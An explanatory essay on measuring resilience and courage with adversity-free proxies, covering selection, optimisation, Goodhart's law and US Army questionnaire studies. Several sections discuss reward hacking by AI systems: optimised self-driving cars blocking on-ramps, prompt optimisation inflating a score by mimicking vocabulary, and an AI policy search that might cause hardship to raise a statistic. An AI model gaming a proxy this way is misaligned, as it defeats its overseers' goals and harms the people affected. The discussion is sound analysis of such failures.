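# Measuring resilience and moral character without exposing people to hardship

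## What is being measured, and why hardship makes it difficult

Resilience is the capacity to stay well, or to recover quickly, when life goes badly. Courage is the readiness to do what is right despite danger. Armies, schools and emergency services would like to know in advance how much of either a person has, but people show these traits fully only under adversity, which means hardship, danger, loss or pressure that they actually undergo. An ambulance service cannot arrange a train crash to see how a new paramedic will behave. So psychologists and institutions use stand-ins such as questionnaires, colleagues' opinions, physiological measurements and invented dilemmas. How good a stand-in has to be depends on its use, and the standard is highest when the user is trying to raise the score.

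### An agency with 10,000 people in its care

Suppose a government orders an agency to raise the resilience of 10,000 people who live along a river that floods, and to show in three years that it has done so. The agency may hand the work to an AI system, which then decides which programmes to fund, whom to enrol and what to count. Either way, someone has to choose a number to measure resilience, because the agency must show that it has risen.

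The river agency's case is invented, but the US Army has had the same two-part task and used a questionnaire to get the number. In 2009 it launched a programme called Comprehensive Soldier Fitness to teach soldiers to be psychologically strong in adversity such as combat. According to Army News Service's *Study concludes Master Resilience Training effective* (2012), the Army required every soldier, active or reserve, to fill in an online questionnaire on psychological health once a year. In *The Comprehensive Soldier Fitness Program Evaluation*, Lester, Harms and colleagues (2011) assessed the programme's training using soldiers' reports of their own resilience and psychological health.

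### A trait that may never show

Resilience and courage are dispositions, properties defined by how something would behave under certain conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A vase that has never broken is still fragile if it would break when dropped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes that an object's actual behaviour never seems necessary for its having a disposition. The psychologist Denny Borsboom's column *Ivory Tower* (2024) points out that many psychological concepts are dispositions of this kind. Calling someone resilient is a claim about how they would cope under stress, whether or not they ever face it. Two residents of the river valley can therefore differ in resilience even if neither has ever seen a flood.

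Borsboom also points out that no single material make-up makes vases fragile. A vase can be fragile in indefinitely many ways, and there are as many ways to break one. If resilience is like that, the agency should not expect to find one feature of the mind or body that all resilient people share and that it could measure instead of watching them cope.

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that the courageous man in the proper sense is fearless in the face of a noble death, and that the emergencies of war are the clearest occasion for this. He also noticed that people can be calm in danger for other reasons. Experienced sailors stay calm in a storm because their experience gives them hope of surviving it, whereas the courageous man at sea has given up hope and is still fearless. An observer on deck might see no difference, so even behaviour under real danger, which is the best evidence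 there is, can mislead about the trait behind it.

### Trait and outcome

Psychologists have used the word "resilience" for two different things. According to *Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience* (Kalisch, Russo and Müller, 2024), researchers in the 1970s often assumed that some beneficial personality trait kept people mentally healthy under stress, and they called that trait resilience. On this view, a person has a certain amount of resilience even when they are not under stress, and a well-made questionnaire could in principle measure it.

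Researchers began to doubt this view when they found that good outcomes are associated with many factors, including skills that people can learn and things outside the person, such as support from others. People who come through hard times also often develop new strengths as they do, so whatever carried them through may not have been there at the start. Many researchers now define resilience as an outcome instead, meaning that a person keeps their mental health, or quickly regains it, during and after adversity.

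Defining resilience as an outcome affects how it can be measured. *What is resilience?*, by the research group intresa, says that one can tell whether someone stayed healthy only once the hard times are over. A companion page, *How can we measure resilience?*, adds that no questionnaire, gene test or brain scan taken before or during the hardship can measure resilience in this sense. A researcher needs to assess mental health at least twice, before the hardship and some time after it, and must also record how much hardship there was.

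Researchers define resilience differently. *Loss, Trauma, and Human Resilience* (George Bonanno, 2004) distinguishes it from recovery. A resilient person may sleep badly for several weeks after a bereavement but keeps functioning, while a recovering person has symptoms that disrupt normal life, usually for at least several months, before returning to their earlier level. *Resilience to potential trauma and adversity through regulatory flexibility* (Bonanno, Chen and Galatzer-Levy) also limits the term to people who stay relatively stable and healthy throughout. Kalisch, Russo and Müller use a broader definition, which counts someone as comparatively resilient if they struggle for a while but end up close to where they began. A valley resident who is depressed for six months after a flood and then gets well could count as resilient under one definition but not another, so the agency's figure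 would depend on which it used.

The two senses are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The agency cares about how its people would fare in the next flood, which is a disposition, and the best available evidence of that disposition is an outcome, namely how they fared in the last flood. But the two definitions can still disagree about whether the agency has succeeded. If it organises neighbours to check on one another, and more people stay well after the next flood as a result, it has succeeded by the outcome definition even though it may not have changed anyone in the sense the trait definition requires. There is less room to succeed this way with courage and other parts of moral character, because people usually use "courage" to mean a quality of the person, and a good network of neighbours does not give anyone that quality.

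### The working vocabulary

A *proxy* is a measurement that stands in for the trait one cares about. For example, the agency might ask residents to rate, from 1 to 5, how well "I get over setbacks quickly" describes them. An *adversity-free proxy*, such as this rating, is one that can be collected without exposing people to hardship.

The *criterion* is what people do, or how they fare, under real adversity, and it is the standard for checking the proxy. In the valley, it might be whether a resident is working, sleeping and free of depression a year after the river flooded their house.

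*Validity* is how well the proxy predicts the criterion. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1. In the flood example, r would be close to 1 if the residents who rated themselves highest reliably did best afterwards, and about 0 if their ratings had no bearing on how they did. The cleanest way to find r is a *prospective study*, which measures the proxy before the hardship and the criterion after it. For example, residents would rate themselves in spring, the flood would come in autumn, and researchers would interview them the following year.

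*Selection* means using a score to choose among people as they are. If the agency needs 200 volunteers for flood rescue, it takes the 200 highest scorers, which doesn't make any of them more resilient.

*Optimisation* means acting on people or institutions to raise the score. The agency tries five training courses, picks the one followed by the largest rise in ratings, and enrols everyone in it.

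*Gaming* means raising the score without raising the trait. A course instructor tells residents which answers make the valley look good, and they oblige.

Computer scientists who study how people respond to automated decisions distinguish fairly precisely between gaming and honest improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) treats a person's response to a scoring rule as an intervention in a system of causes and effects. The response is improvement if it changes what the score is meant to predict, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. In an example from *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of this research, a student who studies more to pass an admission threshold is improving, because studying makes them a better candidate. The distinction depends on whether the feature that changed is a cause of the outcome or only a sign of it.

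Under this definition, a measure can be gamed without anyone cheating. Suppose residents with many friends tend to give cheerful answers, and also tend to cope well with floods because of those friends. A course that teaches cheerfulness will make the answers more cheerful but won't give residents more friends, though its instructors may be entirely sincere. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once someone makes it a target, covers both sincere and dishonest cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which is about training AI systems, lists both as types of Goodhart's law.

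### The trade-off

The agency could try to avoid proxies by counting only the resilience people have already shown, but their scores would then depend partly on the hardship they had faced.

A meaningful resilience score has to take account of the hardship a person has faced. intresa's researchers write that staying healthy in the absence of stressors is not resilience, and that a given degree of impairment is a more resilient outcome after a strong stressor than after a weak one. *The Frequent Stressor and Mental Health Monitoring-Paradigm* (Kalisch, Köber and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary students who develop similar, moderate symptoms of depression in their first two years at university. Student A has moved to a distant and expensive city, made no friends, lost her boyfriend and failed important exams. Student B has also lost her boyfriend, but has otherwise had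 an easy time. A is more resilient, because she has as few symptoms as B after much more hardship. A researcher who ignored exposure would miss this difference, and would also credit people with resilience when they had only faced less hardship. Money, for instance, can protect a newly disabled person from bills and lost income that would otherwise add to the strain of the disability.

This method is sound for an observer, but it creates a bad incentive for an agency with a target. In an invented example, the river floods the homes of 300 residents in an ordinary year, and 200 of them stay well. If the agency reports the number of people who have shown resilience, it reports 200. It then neglects the embankment, and the river floods the homes of another 3,000 residents. People cope exactly as well as before, so 2,000 of the newly flooded stay well and 1,000 do not. The agency now reports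 2,200, eleven times the earlier figure, although nobody's resilience has changed and 1,000 more people are ill. If it had repaired the embankment and kept everyone dry, it would have reported zero.

Reporting the share of households who stay well, instead of the number, helps in part because it keeps the figure at two thirds in both years. But the share rises if the extra floods are shallow. If the water reaches only the cellars of those 3,000 homes and 2,900 of the households stay well, the total is 3,100 of 3,300, or 94 per cent.

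The obvious repair is to adjust for how severe the hardship was, and Kalisch and Köber's group propose a careful way of doing so. In their illustrative study, participants report every three months on 27 kinds of life event and 58 kinds of daily hassle, and on their mental health problems. The researchers work out what level of problems is normal in the sample for each level of exposure. A person's score is the difference:

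score = actual problems − problems normal for that exposure

A negative score means fewer problems than the norm, which suggests resilience. Suppose the agency fixes the norm in its opening year at 2 points of symptoms plus half a point for each stressor. A woman with four stressors and 4 points of symptoms scores 0. Then the agency's own delays bring her four more stressors, through lost paperwork and late payments, and her symptoms rise by 1 point. The norm for eight stressors is 6 points and she has 5, so her score improves to −1 and she counts as more resilient, even though the agency has made her worse off. The agency could get the same credit more easily by prompting residents to remember more hassles, since exposure is self-reported too. Recalculating the norm every year from the same 10,000 people would not make the score a sound target either, because differences from a sample's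 own fitted norm average out to zero whether or not its resilience has changed.

None of this counts against using the method for research, as its designers intended. Few officials would deliberately flood a valley to raise a statistic, but they could more easily drift into neglect. An AI system searching for policies that raise the statistic will treat causing a flood as an option unless someone has ruled it out.

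Adversity-free proxies remove that particular incentive to create hardship because they can be scored without it. Four kinds are in common use or under study. On self-report scales, people rate how far they agree with statements about how they handle difficulty. Peers and superiors who have seen a person at work can also provide ratings. Physiological markers, such as variation in the time between heartbeats, can be measured at rest. In response to hypothetical dilemmas and described situations, people say what they would do in an emergency.

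All four measures are more loosely linked to the trait because they are taken when the conditions that would bring out resilience or courage are absent. Using any of them means assuming that something visible in calm carries over to a crisis. Scores on all four can also rise for reasons unrelated to the trait. Residents can learn the approved answers, colleagues can agree to rate one another kindly, and slow breathing during a reading can shift a heart measurement.

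A score that depends on hardship tracks the trait closely, but it rewards whoever exposes people to the hardship. Proxies that avoid hardship are safe to collect, though they track the trait less closely and are easier to raise without improving it. The size of both weaknesses probably differs a good deal from one proxy to another.

### Three things to do with a score

Whether a loose link is good enough depends on what the measure is used for. The least demanding use is to *describe a group*, as when the agency may only want to know whether the villages upstream are, on average, more resilient than those downstream. Random individual errors largely cancel in an average. If each person's score is off by about 10 points at random, the average of 10,000 scores is off by about a tenth of a point. Errors that lean the same way across a whole village do not cancel, so a village where people are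 expected to be modest will seem less resilient than it is. Still, as long as the results have no consequences for residents, they have little reason to distort their answers.

To *select individuals*, the agency needs more, because errors that cancel out in an average now affect particular people. The rescue team might turn away a steady volunteer or send a shaky one out in a boat. Candidates also know what the score is for, so some will present themselves to suit it. The score must still predict good conduct in a flood among people like these candidates when a place on the team is at stake, but the agency does not need to know why it does.

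To *optimise* is the hardest use, because the agency then interferes with the relationship between scores and coping that it relies on. A correlation between high scores and coping well, found among people whom nobody was trying to change, does not show that raising someone's score will help them cope. Raising it will help only if the agency's method works through the trait itself, and continues to do so while instructors, managers and perhaps software keep looking for easier ways to raise the score.

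Institutions easily move from one use of a questionnaire to another because the questionnaire itself stays the same. The psychologists Angela Duckworth and David Yeager warned American schools about this in a review of measures of self-control, grit and similar qualities. In the American Educational Research Association's *Researchers Urge Caution in Using Measures of Students’ “Non-Cognitive” Skills* (2015), Yeager says researchers did not develop the measures to decide whether a programme works or whom to hire, promote or fire. Duckworth says there that schools should not, for now, use them for broader accountability. The river agency's order requires that kind of use, because the agency must raise the number and the government will judge it by the result.

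## How valid a proxy must be for selection and for optimisation

When the agency picks its 200 flood-rescue volunteers, a short formula shows what a given validity is worth.

### What a correlation buys in selection

If the agency takes the highest scorers, their average resilience exceeds the population's by

gain in trait = r × i

The gain is in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. The letter i stands for *selection intensity*, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen people's average score exceeds everyone's average score. Researchers measure r against the criterion, which is how people fare under adversity, so the gain is strictly in that criterion.

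Breeders use the same quantity, i, to predict the results of selective breeding. For scores that follow a bell curve, *Selection intensity* (Mackay, 2020), a manual for crop breeders, calculates i by dividing the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off by the proportion chosen. This gives an i of 1.755 for the top 10% and 2.665 for the top 1%.

The validity r matters because a high score is only partly due to the trait. If score and trait are linearly related, people who score one standard deviation above average are, on average, r standard deviations above average in the trait. A group whose scores average i standard deviations above the mean is therefore, on average, r × i standard deviations above the mean in the trait.

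| Validity | Gain from taking the top 10% | Gain from taking the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| r = 0.45 | 0.79 | 1.20 |
| r = 1 | 1.755 | 2.665 |

If all 10,000 residents took the test, the 200 volunteers would be the top 2%, for whom i is 2.421. If the agency drew lots instead, about 100 of the 200 would be more resilient than the typical resident. Choosing them by a test with a validity of 0.12 would raise that number to about 123, and a validity of 0.45 would raise it to about 177.

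So selection has no minimum validity, since any r above zero gives a better team than a lottery. The agency only has to decide whether the improvement is worth the price of the test and the unfairness to people it wrongly turns away. A better test usually helps more than a bigger pool of candidates. Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% takes ten times as many candidates per place and raises the gain by about half, while moving from r = 0.12 to r = 0.45 nearly quadruples it.

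The formula works only if the relationship stays linear up to the highest scores. When candidates fake their answers, r usually falls, and the formula must then use the lower value.

### Why r guarantees nothing once someone pushes the score

The correlation r between a proxy score and resilience describes a population in which nobody has yet tried to raise scores. A course that raises everyone's score by one standard deviation therefore won't necessarily raise their resilience by r standard deviations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a correlation among observed outcomes from the expected consequences of a policy.

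Suppose that a resident's score is the sum of two things:

score = trait + gaming

A point of resilience costs 5, because it takes months of practice with a counsellor. A point of gaming costs 1, the price of a leaflet on how to answer. With a budget of 10 per resident, the agency can buy 2 points of resilience, which raises the score by 2, or 10 points of gaming, which raises it by 10. Every unit of money moved from leaflets to counselling lowers the score by 0.8 points, so an agency that wants the highest score buys 10 points of gaming and no resilience.

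The proxy may have been highly valid beforehand. If the trait had a standard deviation of 10 points across the valley, gaming had one of only 2, and the two were uncorrelated, then r was 10/√(10² + 2²), or 0.98. On the straight line, a 10-point rise in score goes with a 9.6-point rise in the trait, but here the trait does not rise at all. Even if nobody had ever gamed a score of this kind, so that r was 1, the leaflets would still have cost 1 and left the trait unchanged.

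The agency would not discover the problem by measuring r again, either. Everyone's score has risen by the same 10 points, so the residents keep their order and r is still 0.98. To detect the problem, someone would have to compare how residents fared in floods before and after the programme, or how participants fared compared with non-participants.

The outcome in this example depends on the prices, and r contains no information about them. If a point of gaming cost 6, the same agency would buy 2 points of resilience. Prices can also change as the agency buys more. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that divides a fixed capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a proxy score. In the baseline model that score is logarithmic, so each further unit of diverted capacity adds less to it. If leaflets had similarly diminishing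 returns, the river agency would buy them until the next point cost more than 5, then spend the rest of its budget on counselling. A large enough budget would then buy some resilience.

Easy ways to game a proxy do occur in practice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case of prompt optimisation, in which software alters an AI model's instructions to raise its score. After one alteration, a measure of how well the model's rationales aligned with the desired ones rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The increase came from mimicking vocabulary, and the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

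Some inaccurate scores are harmless, however. The same paper points out that a proxy equal to the true value plus a constant ranks everything correctly, so picking the best by that proxy cannot do systematic harm. If every resident overstates their resilience by exactly half a point, the agency loses nothing. The harmful errors are those that grow with whatever the optimiser encourages.

### Four ways for the link to break

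*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart already appears in the selection formula. A score is part trait and part noise, so the highest scorers tend to have both a lot of the trait and lucky noise. At r = 0.45, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in score but only 1.20 in resilience. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the least worrying of the four forms, since the selected team is still better than average and the agency can calculate the shortfall in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the effect with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone, and suggests that this form is the easiest to overcome because one can use Bayes' rule to discount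 high scores.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Wind gauges can read too low in winds beyond their design limit, so the usual relationship between readings and damage can fail in a hurricane. In the valley, residents who give themselves 4 for getting over setbacks may well cope better than those who give themselves 2. But those who give the top answer to every question may include people who deny that anything could hurt them and will ignore an order to evacuate. This would not show up in data from the middle of the scale, which is why *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones.

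*Causal* Goodhart occurs only when someone intervenes. Suppose that resilient people sleep better and that good sleep improves a heart measurement taken at rest. If the agency hands out sleeping pills, the readings improve but no longer reflect resilience, because they now depend on the pills. This can happen even if the original correlation was real. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a sound model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a similar example for language models. If informative answers tend to be both good and long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and optimising for its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

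*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. If the agency pays instructors for each point of improvement, an instructor can hold the opening test late on a Friday, when everyone is tired, and the closing test on a sunny Saturday morning. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a "cobra effect", after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and some people began to breed them.

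Selecting volunteers by score exposes the agency to regressional and extremal failures, and to adversarial failures if candidates fake their responses. A programme to raise the score adds causal failures because it is an intervention, and it gives the staff a reason to game the score too.

### When honest work goes to the wrong task

Staff can also defeat a target's purpose without gaming it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the test. The river agency's caseworkers might be in the same position. Their resilience classes affect the ratings, but their visits to isolated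 residents to plan how each would get out in a flood do not.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides their time between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and only the total amount of work tires them. They are content to do a certain amount without any incentive, and beyond that more work is a burden. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured results. If the bonus is above zero, the worker puts every hour into the measured task, because time on the unmeasured one earns nothing extra. Without a bonus, they do the amount they are content with and split it as the employer instructs, since they don't mind how it is divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the job is worth nothing to the employer without the unmeasured part, so the best contract of this type has no bonus.

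The caseworkers would still stop their visits however valid the agency made its ratings of the measured task, so bad measurement of that task does not explain the result.

However, the model relies on the strong assumptions that hours on one task compete directly with hours on the other and that the unmeasured work is indispensable. The case for a bonus is stronger when one task makes the other easier. For instance, caseworkers who learn in class which residents live alone can plan their visits faster. Employers can also divide the work differently, and the model supports giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest.

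Some evidence suggests that businesses behave as the model predicts. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, fast-food franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of near-identical company-owned stores typically receive no explicit incentive pay. In the model, this is because a manager on commission would neglect the long-term value of a store that belongs to someone else, although firms could have other reasons for the difference. The article also describes a case of outright gaming, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

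*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to AI, with the AI system as the worker and its designer as the employer.

### A correlation that holds until someone optimises

AI researchers often train a system to maximise a reward, a number that stands in for what they want. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the premise that designers choose this number by picturing ordinary behaviour and picking a quantity that correlates with the goal in that setting. A *policy* is a rule for acting, and the *base policy*, or reference policy, is the one that produces the ordinary behaviour. A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true goal across the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the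 true goal than the base policy.

One of their tests was a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. In ordinary driving, journeys get shorter as average speed rises. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway sped up while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, where less negative is better, fell from −2,280 to −57,380. The researchers found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in the training of a language model and in a toy problem about watering tomatoes.

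They also prove a lower limit on how the true goal fares:

gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far behaviour has moved from that policy. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it becomes large when the new policy often does things that used to be rare. If the right-hand side is above zero, the goal must have improved.

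The theorem assumes that the proxy has correlation r with the true goal under the base policy, so anyone using it must know r. The new policy must also never do anything that the base policy never did. Even then, the limit may not help. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the right-hand side cannot exceed zero for any policy.

When the limit is applied to choosing volunteers, selecting the top share p of a population gives a χ² of 1/p − 1, which is 9 for the top 10% and 99 for the top 1%. The right-hand side is then above zero only if r exceeds 0.81 for the top 10%, or 0.96 for the top 1%. The selection formula required only an r above zero because it assumed a straight-line relationship between the score and resilience. The theorem covers every relationship with the same r, including one in which resilience rises with the score for most people but falls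 sharply among the highest scorers.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper limit from the worst case over all such relationships. At r = 0.45, their formula allows the top 10% to be as much as 1.38 standard deviations less resilient than average, whereas a straight-line relationship would make them 0.79 more resilient. Such a perverse relationship is unlikely, but ruling it out requires checking how the top scorers actually fared, because the correlation alone cannot. *Whether or Where?* (2026) develops a check of this kind for AI-generated answers, comparing the proxy's ranking with true quality inside a fixed pool. The check requires known outcomes, and for resilience those come only from people who have been through hardship.

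Optimisation usually moves people much further from their ordinary behaviour than selection does. In the leaflet example, gaming had a standard deviation of 2 and rose by 10 points, which makes χ² about 72 billion. So although r was 0.98, the theorem guarantees only that resilience has not dropped by more than about 54,000 standard deviations, a bound too loose to be useful. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation places no constraint on behaviour that never occurred under the reference policy, so the true reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

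A tiny example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has the same structure. A text generator has three possible outputs:

| Output | How often it occurs | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and quality correlate at about 0.88 across ordinary output, because the third output is too rare to lower the correlation much. But a system that maximises the reward produces only the third output, and average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.40.

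The danger grows as the optimiser gets better at finding such rare cases. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent does worse by maximising a proxy than by acting with no information about the goal, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. A sufficiently limited agent can still benefit from the same kind of proxy. A score that is adequate for a village committee may therefore be inadequate for an AI system that searches thousands of programmes.

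### Why rare, enormous errors are the worst

Two proxies with the same r can behave quite differently among the highest scorers, depending on how their errors are distributed. Errors are *light-tailed* if they quickly become extremely rare as their size increases, as deviations from average height do. They are *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay, as the largest private fortunes do.

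The agency could test the 10,000 residents, whose true resilience has a standard deviation of 1 point, with either of two hypothetical questionnaires. Questionnaire A has bell-shaped errors, also with a standard deviation of 1 point, and its validity is 0.71. Questionnaire B is exactly right except for ten randomly chosen residents, to whom a software fault gives 20 extra points, a crude imitation of a heavy tail. Its validity is 0.85, and it is better for choosing the top 10%, with a gain of 1.74 standard deviations against 1.24 for A. But if the agency wants only the ten best people, to lead the rescue boats, A is better. The top ten on A average 2.38 standard deviations above the mean, while the top ten on B are the residents with faulty scores, who are on average no more resilient than anyone else.

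Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of this contrast. They take a score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error, and keep raising the threshold for selection. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of whatever passes the threshold falls back to the population average. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, that average rises without bound. A very high score most likely comes from an extreme error in the first case, and at least partly from a high true value in the second.

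Optimising a measure can also harm the goal it stands for. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call a case "weak" when pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, and "strong" when it does harm. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which one occurs.

These results assume that errors are unrelated to the trait, which is doubtful for resilience because the people most shaken by setbacks may be the keenest to deny it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When trait and error are both bell-shaped and the trait varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps raising the trait even if the two are related. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which people with the least of the trait have the largest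 errors, and stricter selection drives the trait to its minimum. In that example, a *lighter* tail makes the trait fall faster. Heavy tails are therefore more dangerous than light ones when errors are independent of the trait, but an agency would also need to know how its errors relate to the trait.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two fairly small scoring models of the kind developers use to train chatbots. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails, though they think the errors are probably not independent of quality. They note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. This applies to questionnaires, because a fixed scale such as 1 to 5 limits how wrong a rating can be. Choosing from a finite pool also helps. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that picking the best of n answers limits how far the score can diverge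 from quality, and so avoids the severe failures that are possible when developers train a model on a heavy-tailed score. Neither protection would have helped the agency with the leaflets, because its problem was how easily people could game the score.

### What each use requires

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that a proxy needs validation under the same selection pressures and interventions it will guide. For the river agency, that means checking the score against how people fare in floods while the programme to raise scores is running.

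| Use | Validity needed | What else must be true | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a group | A low r can be enough if the errors are random | Errors lean the same way in every group under comparison, and nothing depends on the answers | One village answers more modestly than another and seems less resilient |
| Select individuals | Any r above zero brings some gain if the relationship is a straight line, and r × i gives its size | r comes from similar candidates with a place at stake, and the relationship holds among the top scorers | Large errors or faked answers fill the top places |
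| Optimise | No value of r from before the programme is enough, not even 1 | The programme raises the score through the trait, gaming costs more than real improvement, unmeasured work does not suffer, and checks against the criterion continue | The score rises and the trait does not |

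## Self-report scales

A questionnaire takes residents a few minutes and exposes nobody to hardship, so it is the obvious first choice for an agency with 10,000 people to measure. But it relies on people knowing how they would cope and saying so honestly.

### What the scales ask

The Connor-Davidson Resilience Scale is one of the most popular and consists of 25 statements, such as "I am able to adapt when changes occur". Respondents rate each one from 0 ("not true at all") to 4 ("true nearly all of the time"), for a total between 0 and 100. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, early analyses found five clusters among the statements: competence and tenacity, trust in one's instincts and tolerance of unpleasant feelings, acceptance of change and secure relationships, control, and spiritual influences. The clusters can differ between settings, so the usual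 advice is to use only the total.

Many of the statements describe things that might help a person cope, rather than coping itself. UC San Diego's published list includes having a strong sense of purpose, liking challenges and taking pride in one's achievements. A resident could have all of these and still cope badly when their house flooded. *The Brief Resilience Scale* (Smith, Dalen and colleagues, 2008) makes this objection to earlier questionnaires and introduces one whose statements are only about bouncing back.

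Their scale has six statements, which the German survey *Pharmacological neuroenhancement and the ability to recover from stress* prints in full. Three are positive, such as "It does not take me long to recover from a stressful event", and three are negative, such as "It is hard for me to snap back when something bad happens". Respondents answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers then reverse the answers to the negative statements, so that a 2 becomes a 4, and average all six. A resident who gives 4 to the positive statements and 2 to the negative ones scores 4, while one who gives 4 to everything, perhaps out of a habit of agreeing, scores 3.

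The Brief Resilience Scale measures resilience more directly, but it is harder to answer well because people who have had easy lives can only guess. It gives a sheltered twenty-year-old's guess the same weight as the answer of a sixty-year-old who remembers how she coped with losing her husband and her business.

The timing of the answers also matters. *A psychobiological resilience factor for mental health across the lifespan* checked the Brief Resilience Scale on 164,929 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Participants filled in the scale at a late follow-up, and the researchers looked back at how they had felt during earlier adversity. Because the answers came last, this kind of check can show that the scale records how people have fared, but not that it predicts how they will fare.

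Scores also change with a person's state of mind. In *Development of a new resilience scale*, Connor and Davidson (2003) gave their questionnaire to patients in treatment trials for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Scores rose most in the patients who improved most, and fell in those who improved little or not at all. Connor and Davidson took this as a sign that treatment can increase resilience. The same pattern would appear if people simply rated themselves as tougher when they felt better.

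### Before and after Afghanistan

The US Army is one of the few organisations that know in advance that thousands of their people are about to face hardship. Campbell-Sills, Kessler and colleagues (2017) used this to run a large prospective study, *Predictive validity and correlates of self-assessed resilience among U.S. Army soldiers*. They cut 17 candidate questions to five rather than use either of the scales above, and the five covered nearly everything that a ten-question version measured. Soldiers rated how well they stay calm and work out what to do in a crisis, cope with stress, try another method when the usual one fails, get on with others when necessary, and see the funny side when things are tense. Each rating ran from poor (0) to excellent (4), for a total between 0 and 20.

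One group was 38,507 recruits who answered shortly before basic training. The other was 8,558 experienced soldiers who answered one or two months before their brigades left for Afghanistan in 2012. The researchers questioned the second group again within a month of their return, and then three and nine months later. To test prediction, they used the 3,526 soldiers who completed every follow-up and who, before leaving, had never had PTSD, a major depressive episode, generalised anxiety disorder, panic disorder or suicidal thoughts.

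They reported the results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 0.65 means that a soldier who scores one standard deviation higher has 0.65 times the odds, which would be a risk of about 14% rather than 20%. All three odds ratios are adjusted for background, childhood maltreatment and recent stress.

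| Who answered | What the score went with | Odds ratio per standard deviation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits | A disorder in the past month | 0.65 (0.62 to 0.68) |
| Soldiers about to deploy | A new disorder by nine months after return | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.98) |
| Soldiers about to deploy | Saying, three months after return, that they now handle stress "a lot better" | 1.36 (1.24 to 1.49) |

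The figure for recruits makes the scale look better than it is, because they rated their resilience and reported their symptoms in the same survey. A depressed recruit is likely to think he handles stress badly, so his low score may be a result of the depression. Campbell-Sills and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that two self-reports can correlate partly because both are self-reports. Someone who likes to appear strong will overrate their resilience and also underreport their symptoms.

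The deployment figure avoids most of that problem, since none of these soldiers had a disorder that could affect their responses when they answered, but it shows a much weaker association. Of these soldiers, 23.4% developed a disorder during the deployment or in the nine months after it. If that was the risk for an average scorer, an odds ratio of 0.91 implies a risk of about 22% for someone one standard deviation above average and about 25% for someone one standard deviation below.

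The scale did better at predicting improved coping, but both the scale and that outcome measure soldiers' opinions of their own ability to handle stress. A soldier who thinks he handles stress well before he leaves will probably still think so when he returns. Most of the soldiers said that deployment had improved their ability to handle stress, so the researchers counted only the answer "a lot better" as improvement.

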